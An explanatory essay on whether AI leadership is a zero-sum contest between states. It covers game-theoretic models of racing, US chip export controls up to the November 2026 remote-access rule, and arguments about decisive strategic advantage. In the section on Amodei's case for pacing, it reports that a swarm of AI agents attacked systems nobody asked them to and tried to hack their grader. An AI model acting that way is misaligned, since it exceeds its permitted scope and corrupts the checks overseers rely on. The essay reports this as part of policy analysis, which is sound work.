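# Is AI leadership a zero-sum contest between states, and does technology decoupling make it one?

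## Zero-sum contests and technology decoupling explained

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 much of their dispute over technology has concerned the hardware AI runs on. The US government requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It has repeatedly revised those rules, which Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes as an effort to preserve the US lead while weighing national security against trade. Officials and journalists commonly call the rivalry a race, which implies a finishing line and a single winner. Whether AI has either is disputed, and the answer matters for policy because a government that believes only one side can win has little reason to slow down for safety or agree on limits with its rival. Either step would seem to help the other side.

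Technology decoupling means deliberately cutting the flow of chips, computing power, models, capital and researchers between rival states. It comes in degrees. On the day in November 2026 when his administration tightened the chip rules, President Trump said that selling less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Decoupling might be a sensible response to a contest that is already zero-sum, or it might help make a contest zero-sum by changing how each government sees the other. Telling these possibilities apart requires some definitions.

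### Zero-sum, positive-sum and winner-takes-all

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both. When two friends play poker, for example, they end the night with the same total amount of money they brought, so one player's winnings are the other's losses. The players have nothing to negotiate about, since any change that helps one hurts the other by the same amount.

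In a positive-sum contest, some outcomes are better for both sides than others. Trade is the usual example. The term does not imply goodwill. Trading partners can fight bitterly over how to split the gains, and each may be tempted to cheat, but both would lose if the trade ended.

In a winner-takes-all contest, such as a race for a patent, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize. This is different from a zero-sum contest, though people often confuse the two. In an invented example, two equally matched rivals race for a prize worth 100, which an accident along the way would destroy. If both go slowly and the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, each can expect 45. If both hurry and the chance rises to 40 per cent, each can expect 30. Only one rival can win, but an accident would leave both with nothing, and both would gain from a binding agreement to go slowly.

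AI leadership is zero-sum by definition if it means rank, because only one state can be first. Any share of a total is zero-sum too. If the American share of the world's AI chips rises by five percentage points, the combined share of all other countries must fall by five. But states presumably want rank for the sake of other things, such as wealth or safety from attack, and one state's gain in these need not be another's loss. The claim that AI leadership is zero-sum is therefore interesting only if it is about these benefits. It would come close to being true of them if AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

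### Relative gains and the security dilemma

A state's relative gains are what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose an agreement would bring state A a benefit of 3 and state B a benefit of 5. A will sign if it cares only about its own benefit, but if it also minds B's gain, it may refuse a deal that would make it richer. A rivalry weight, ψ (the Greek letter psi), can express how much a state minds. It is 0 if the state is indifferent to its rival's gains and 1 if it minds them as much as an equal loss of its own. The deal is worth 3 − 5ψ to A, which is positive only if ψ is below 0.6.

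A government can have a high rivalry weight without being spiteful. It may expect its rival to spend income earned now on weapons later, and so count the rival's gain as a future loss to itself.

The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, is a related trap. One state takes steps to protect itself, which makes its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both end up less secure, although neither meant to attack. The dilemma is most severe when the same equipment has peaceful and military uses, because an observer then cannot infer a state's intentions from what it buys. AI chips fit that description fairly well, since the processors that train a commercial chatbot can also train a military system.

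Concern for relative gains and the security dilemma assume different motives. A state concerned with relative gains minds its rival's success, but a security dilemma can arise even between states that don't mind each other's success, provided that each fears what the other might do.

### A worked illustration

In this example, two states develop AI, and each chooses between two policies. Careful means testing systems thoroughly and accepting delay, and Race means putting speed first. In each cell of the table below, the first number is what the row state gets and the second is what its rival gets. The numbers are made up to show the logic.

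| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

When two states each value only their own payoff (ψ = 0), each does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, a state gets 6 by being careful and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its policy alone, but both states are better off under mutual care.

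Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to its rival being careful. The expected value of care is then 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and that of racing is 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Care is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. In this simple form of the security dilemma, two states without any ill will can end up with 4 each instead of 6 just because each thinks the other will probably race.

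Now let each state value its own payoff minus ψ times the other's. Mutual care becomes worth 6 − 6ψ to each state, and racing against a careful rival becomes worth 5 − 3ψ. A state will keep to mutual care as long as

6 − 6ψ ≥ 5 − 3ψ, that is, as long as ψ ≤ 1/3.

If the rival races, racing is worth 4 − 4ψ and care is worth 3 − 5ψ, so racing is better by 1 + ψ, whatever the rivalry weight. Once ψ passes 1/3, racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is better no matter what the rival does. Yet for every ψ below 1, mutual care is worth more to both states, at 6 − 6ψ, than mutual racing, at 4 − 4ψ. When ψ is between 1/3 and 1, the states are thus in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer, by their own rivalrous standards, that neither did.

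| What the outcome is worth to a state | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1/2 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| It is careful, its rival races | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At ψ = 1, each state values only the difference between the two payoffs, so the two valuations add up to zero in every outcome and the game is zero-sum. Both governments now value mutual care and mutual racing equally and have nothing left to bargain over, even though mutual racing still gives each country 2 units less than mutual care in the original payoffs.

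The facts are the same in all three columns, and only the governments' attitudes differ. So when somebody says that AI is a zero-sum contest, it is worth asking whether they mean the technology or the governments.

With the same numbers, rivalry does damage well below the threshold of 1/3, because it raises the amount of trust that care requires. Specifically, *p* must be at least (1 + ψ)/(2 − 2ψ), which is 50 per cent at ψ = 0, 75 per cent at ψ = 0.2 and 100 per cent at ψ = 1/3. It also takes only one state with a weight above 1/3 to cause a race. That state will race, and its rival, however little weight it gives to relative gains, will then race too, because racing gets it 4 rather than 3.

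The example's weak point is the 5 that a lone racer receives. If it were 7, a state would do better by racing even if it gave no weight to rivalry. The dilemma would then come from the payoffs themselves, and the only change of attitude that could remove it would be actual concern for the other side. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about this number, which represents how much a state gains by getting ahead of a rival that holds back.

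Decoupling could change this game by lowering the gains from mutual care, since two economies that trade less have less to share. It could also lower trust or raise the rivalry weight. But export restrictions do not by themselves show that a government has a high ψ. A state with no interest in relative gains would still refuse to sell weapons to a neighbour that might use them against it, because the harm would lower its own payoff.

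### Where a state can cut access

Making an advanced AI model takes ideas, skilled people, data, electricity and chips. Published ideas cross borders easily, but chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects and very few companies can supply the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading processors for AI. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains that Nvidia originally developed such processors to draw three-dimensional graphics in video games, and that they turned out to suit the large volume of calculation AI requires. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A government with influence over any link in this supply chain can withhold the chips. The US foreign direct product rules extend American control to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

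Compute, the processing power that the chips deliver, is a separate point of control because a company can use chips it doesn't own. It can rent time on processors in a data centre on another continent and use them over the internet.

The last point is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying for its training. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and choose its customers. But weights are a file, and once a developer publishes them, as with an open-weight model, no government can recall the copies. This helps explain why American policy has relied mostly on controlling chips, which officials can at least count at a port.

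### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Each main step closed a gap in an earlier rule or reversed an earlier decision.

| Date | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | Licences for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment bound for China |
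| October 2023 | Tightening | More chips covered, along with more destinations and the foreign branches of Chinese companies |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment | New controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools; 140 more organisations on the trade blacklist |
| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | A worldwide licensing system and a control on some model weights; the next administration declined to enforce it |
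| April to July 2025 | H20 stop and reversal | Washington halted sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then agreed to license them |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | President Trump allowed sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies; licences for five more countries |

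Reuters judged the October 2022 rule to be the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. The rule set performance thresholds, so chip designers could build products just below them, as Nvidia did. The October 2023 revision targeted those products. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the revision was meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

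In December 2024 the Bureau issued rules on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises their aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. On their own, those aims sound purely like concern for relative gains, but the Bureau tied them to an assessment that both developments posed a substantial risk to US national security, which is a claim about harm to the United States itself. Official language of this kind therefore doesn't show whether the motive is relative advantage or protection from harm.

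The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Repealing the text took another eighteen months.

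Policy on direct sales to China went back and forth. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. The government stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, but by July had told Nvidia that it would grant licences. The H200 decision of December 2025 went much further, since the H200 belongs to the class of chip that the controls were meant to keep out of China. Washington also attached a 25 per cent duty, levied when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. A government that regarded every gain for its rival as an equal loss of its own would not allow such sales in return for a duty. At the least, American policy in this period did not reflect a single, steady rivalry weight.

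Chip deliveries to China initially lagged far behind US approvals. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), partly because Beijing itself restricted the imports. Sales then rose to 2.4 billion dollars in the three months to late October, before Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China.

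### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 the controls mostly governed where chips went and did much less to restrict who used them. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia processors and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen. The Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

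The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, ends that arrangement for large customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

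TPP stands for total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Many chips can double their speed by working with numbers half as long, and multiplying by length keeps their TPP the same in either case. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor of an earlier generation, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so an aggregate TPP of 12 million corresponds to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, citing the technology site TechCrunch. One limit of the measure is that TPP does not include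 memory, so the H100 and H200 count the same even though the H200 has considerably more.

The threshold is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the abandoned Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small orders would have been more than twice as high. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the capacity of data centres that share work over a network is counted together. The requirement also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

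Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule is a licensing requirement, not a flat ban, and the Bureau decides on applications case by case (National Law Review, 2026). How strict it is in practice will depend on how many licences the Bureau grants, which can vary a good deal, as the H200 approvals show.

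A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for chips to be diverted to prohibited buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms, while most other legal summaries name only the five countries. The summaries may simply classify the requirements differently, since the rule also restores an older licence requirement for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates.

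The rule finally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. American export law now covers more of the renting of compute than before, but it no longer specifically restricts the export of trained models. It is uncertain whether the Bureau has the authority to do all of this. WilmerHale observe that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the Act, and a data centre operator could use that as a starting point for challenging the rule in court.

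In the week after the rule, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that it had been investigating on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three further measures, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said they would stop shipments to China of chips and the equipment to make them, and tag every exported chip to show which country it reaches. None was law at that point, though Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

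## The case that the leader in AI wins

On 13 September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins". A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that he worried about giving up the American lead and that winning would help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

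He did not explain what winning would mean. It could mean anything from selling the most software to being able to disarm every other country, and AI is a winner-takes-all contest only if it means something close to the latter.

### What winning would mean

In the strongest version of this case, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined this as an advantage large enough for a single AI project to achieve "complete world domination". He considered this possible, with its likelihood depending mostly on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level.

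Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts that the leader in AI will win and sets out a programme for the US government based on that forecast. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will have "complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps even a few months, would be enough. Other advocates of racing use milder terms. Amodei, for instance, has written of "robust military superiority", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out.

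Official American statements are harder to classify. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. At the plan's release, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" (Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*). Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) judges that, in practice, the plan let industry move as fast as it liked.

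The White House also compared AI to the space race, but the comparison fits the strong claim badly. Bostrom estimates that the Soviet Union beat the United States by about four months in launching a satellite and by about one month in sending a human into space. Neither these leads nor the American Moon landing let one country dictate to the other. For AI to be a winner-takes-all contest, it would need some mechanism that the space race lacked.

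### AI that speeds up AI research

The case rests mainly on AI's ability to speed up its own development. Developers use AI systems to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better systems, which speed up the research again. The first country to establish this feedback loop starts compounding its gains before its rivals do.

Compounding alone does not widen a lead in relative terms. If capability rises by a constant percentage each year, a country that starts six months behind stays the same percentage behind. For the relative gap to widen, the growth rate has to rise.

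Bostrom offers a simple model in which it does. The speed of improvement equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. Human researchers supply a constant effort *c*, the AI system adds an effort equal to its own capability *I*, and difficulty falls as capability rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. This gives

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

Bostrom assumes that human effort alone would double capability every 18 months. He measures time from the crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. Capability then doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18. The equation reaches infinity at 18 months, so physical limits would have to stop the process somewhat earlier.

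The table applies the same equation to a rival that follows an identical path six months behind. The leader's capability at the crossover is set to 1.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 times |

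The rival makes no mistakes and never falls more than six months behind, yet its relative position collapses. A six-month lead would not be unusual. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the second superpower to acquire each one trailed the first by between one month and five years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If each advance makes the next one harder, so that difficulty rises in proportion to capability, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)/*I*. Growth then approaches a constant rate, and the gap between leader and rival shrinks in relative terms. Bostrom concedes that nobody has established how difficulty changes in the relevant range. Arguments that slower growth could still produce a decisive advantage have also had problems. *Review of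 Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* revisits one such argument, which its own author found "importantly flawed" a few months after publishing it.

The mechanism requires accelerating growth, and it requires AI to take over nearly all of the research, since otherwise the slower human work would set the pace. It also requires the leader to keep the results to itself. Critics object that rivals can copy or steal them, because ideas leak, engineers change jobs, and spies can take a model's weights. Bostrom accepts that imitation helps rivals catch up, but thinks a country that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. A project run largely by AI would also have fewer disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

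Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms or the finished model. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he expected important breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the laboratories locked down to prevent this. On his account, then, the leader wins only if it can keep its algorithms and models secret, which is a much weaker claim than "whoever wins AI wins". Chips also matter, because a thief needs a great many of them to run a stolen model at the scale its owner does.

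A leading AI project may also be too small to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. Christiano concluded that only very fast change that took most of the world by surprise would produce a decisive advantage. His arithmetic is convincing for a company acting alone but less so for a superpower. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need a far smaller rise in productivity.

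### Military superiority and the nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, but he estimates that the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

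He then supposes that superintelligent AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each calendar year brought ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years would equal the technological gap between the sides in the Gulf War. He argues that the advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. AI systems with superhuman hacking skills might shut down a rival's forces before any of these new weapons were built.

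For this to work, several things all have to be true. Faster research has to produce weapons that work in the field. Those weapons have to reach nearly all of the rival's nuclear force at once. The rival has to wait while its deterrent loses its value, and the leader has to be willing to strike, or at least to credibly threaten to.

A nuclear deterrent is especially hard to eliminate because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. If a state had 600 warheads and an attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, about six would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be roughly 1 in 400. If missile defence then had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each survivor, there would still be a chance of about 6 per cent that at least one got through. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against Iran, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99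 per cent of 300 missiles. The other three would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. A single breakthrough, such as a way into the rival's command system, might disable everything together, but a single countermeasure might also save everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that the political scientist James Fearon takes the second possibility more seriously and argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. They think humans are about as well placed to judge this as gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against assuming that deterrence will survive, but it counts just as much against Aschenbrenner's confidence that it will not.

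The leader's willingness to act is also doubtful. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated using or threatening a first strike to preserve that monopoly. Washington instead proposed international control, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom replies that world conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. A country that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would find conquest more tempting.

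Sceptics also object that capability takes years to become power, because armed forces have to buy new weapons, factories have to make them, and soldiers have to learn to use them. The delay does not by itself remove a lead. If both countries need five years to turn a discovery into equipment, the one that makes the discovery a year earlier gets the equipment a year earlier.

The delay gives the rival time to notice, copy or retaliate, and it shifts the contest towards industrial capacity. This is a problem for the American version of the argument, since Aschenbrenner himself considers China better at building things. He estimates that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He replies that robots would soon do the building and that hacking needs no factories, although he admits that nobody knows how much friction there will be. A lead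 of mere months is therefore most plausibly decisive in cyberattacks, where a rival's defences are also hardest to assess from outside.

### Lock-in of markets and standards

The Action Plan relies more on commerce. A country that buys American chips tends to buy the software that runs on them and then the models that suit the software. Its engineers learn those tools and its companies build products with them, so switching becomes expensive. As the number of users grows, it attracts more developers, and the users' spending funds the next generation of technology. Common practices eventually become formal technical standards. The plan recommends "full-stack" export packages, which combine hardware, models and software, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House also wants to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set the rules.

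Competition for users produces a single winner only if switching stays expensive and users gain a great deal from being on the same system as everyone else. Operating systems meet both conditions to some extent. AI models meet them less clearly, because many are interchangeable behind the same interface. Max Scott, a former US diplomat, argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI progress has no finish line and that the first mover's advantage may be short-lived. He adds that open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also shape technical standards and reduce other countries' reliance on American technology.

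Defenders can reply that a temporary advantage still helps the leader gain the next one. They can also cite the reasoning set out in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI came to do most of the world's work, the computing power available to run it would largely determine a country's economic strength, much as the size of its workforce does now. This makes the economic stakes very high, but a country with half as many chips would still have something like half the output. Lock-in on its own therefore supports a contest for shares, which becomes winner-takes-all only if the economic lead strengthens one of the other two mechanisms.

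### What the view implies for chip exports

If coming second in AI means subjection to the winner, denying a rival chips is worth almost any economic cost. Suppose Americans would consider defeat as bad as losing ten years of national output, about $300 trillion, and that a ban on chip sales to China would cost them $10 billion a year. A year of the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of defeat by more than about 1 in 30,000.

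The same multiplication applies to policies that backfire. If the restriction led China to build its own chip industry sooner, and so raised the probability of defeat by more than 1 in 30,000, it would be a bad policy even if it cost nothing. High stakes make it very important to know whether a policy raises or lowers that probability, but they are not evidence of which it does.

Denying a rival chips also makes sense only if a lack of chips would hold it back. Aschenbrenner doubted this in 2024. He thought China could probably manufacture adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, at some extra expense, and that electricity would be the tighter limit on the largest data centres. He considered it more important to guard algorithms and model weights.

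The mechanisms also imply conflicting policies on selling chips to China, so believing that the leader wins doesn't settle which policy to choose. Military superiority and feedback in research are both reasons to withhold chips, but lock-in is a reason to sell them, because a Chinese developer who depends on Nvidia's software has less incentive to help Nvidia's Chinese competitors improve.

American policy since 2025 looks more mixed than one would expect from a government convinced by Aschenbrenner. Dubach observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude from the H200 decision that Washington has not consistently treated AI as a race.

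### Whether Chinese leaders hold the same view

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The Council also wanted civilian research to serve the armed forces, including in command decisions. American officials have good reason to take these ambitions for rank and national strength seriously. But the plan describes a long programme of industrial development and does not claim that the first country to reach these goals will take all the benefits.

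The "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims mainly to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Its section on international cooperation presents AI as a public good for all countries.

Chinese statements in September 2026 took the same position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Trump by warning against "malicious competition" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*). The People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, urged the two countries to "make AI a new frontier for China-US cooperation" in the week of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping (Mint).

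Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues make a more careful claim, only about what China says and does in public. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that superintelligence had begun to come up in Chinese discussion.

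Public statements are weak evidence, since a country that is behind has reason to recommend cooperation whatever it believes. Spending is slightly better evidence. According to figures in Mint, state-led Chinese funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, while private investors put $285 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because the periods and types of money differ, and Chinese authorities and state-owned banks pledged hundreds of billions more in 2025.

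Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are more telling. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide everything would presumably buy the best chips it could get. Restricting them makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and would rather have its own chip industry than rely on another country's.

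## The case that a protected lead buys time for safety

A lead of a few months could give a country's developers time to be careful, even if it might not let the country dominate its rivals. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model deceives users, and that fixing this would take three months. The company can fix the model and still be first if its nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is only a week behind, stopping to fix the model means losing first place, and the rival's model may reach the public with the same fault. On this view, export controls are partly a safety measure, because a rival that is short of chips stays further behind, which gives the leader more time.

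A lead provides time for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. A government that just wants to win should keep every month of its advantage, so it can agree with a safety-minded government on chip controls and still disagree about what the resulting lead is for.

### Amodei's case for controls and a slower pace

Dario Amodei argues for both chip controls and slowing AI development. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he defended the controls mainly on grounds of power, because he thought they would determine whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models or China had them too.

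By September 2026, Amodei wanted the leaders to slow down too, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, because developers were using it to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

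He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and pace, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These controls would hold China back while American companies slowed down. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted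 the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Support from outside the companies

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks fail and China is determined to race, he wants American developers to use their lead to proceed "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while the United States tries to slow China down to buy more time.

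ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic that the United States can act alone. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, so Washington could regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* also agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

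### When a leader would choose to wait

A developer that is able to wait may still prefer not to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model this choice as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

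A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The risk per unit of time never falls, and usually grows, as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally, and the game is not zero-sum. They also assume that development costs nothing, that both firms have the same top speed and that, in the basic version, each sees the other's progress.

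In the pacing profile, the follower always races. The leader runs to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then waits until either safety or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they advance together at speed *g*. If they are level but slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, waiting is not worthwhile, so they race.

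Whether firms would stick to this depends on the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for a racing firm as the changing rate it faces. Compared with pacing, racing raises a firm's rate of profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) if both firms race and by (1 − *g*)α if only one does, and these two amounts are the cutoffs for λ.

| Effective hazard | Is lasting pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
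|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| λ between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Yes | No |

Either firm would do better by racing than by keeping to the slower pace when risk is low, but when risk is high, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. The slower pace is also more attractive when safety progress is faster or firms are more patient.

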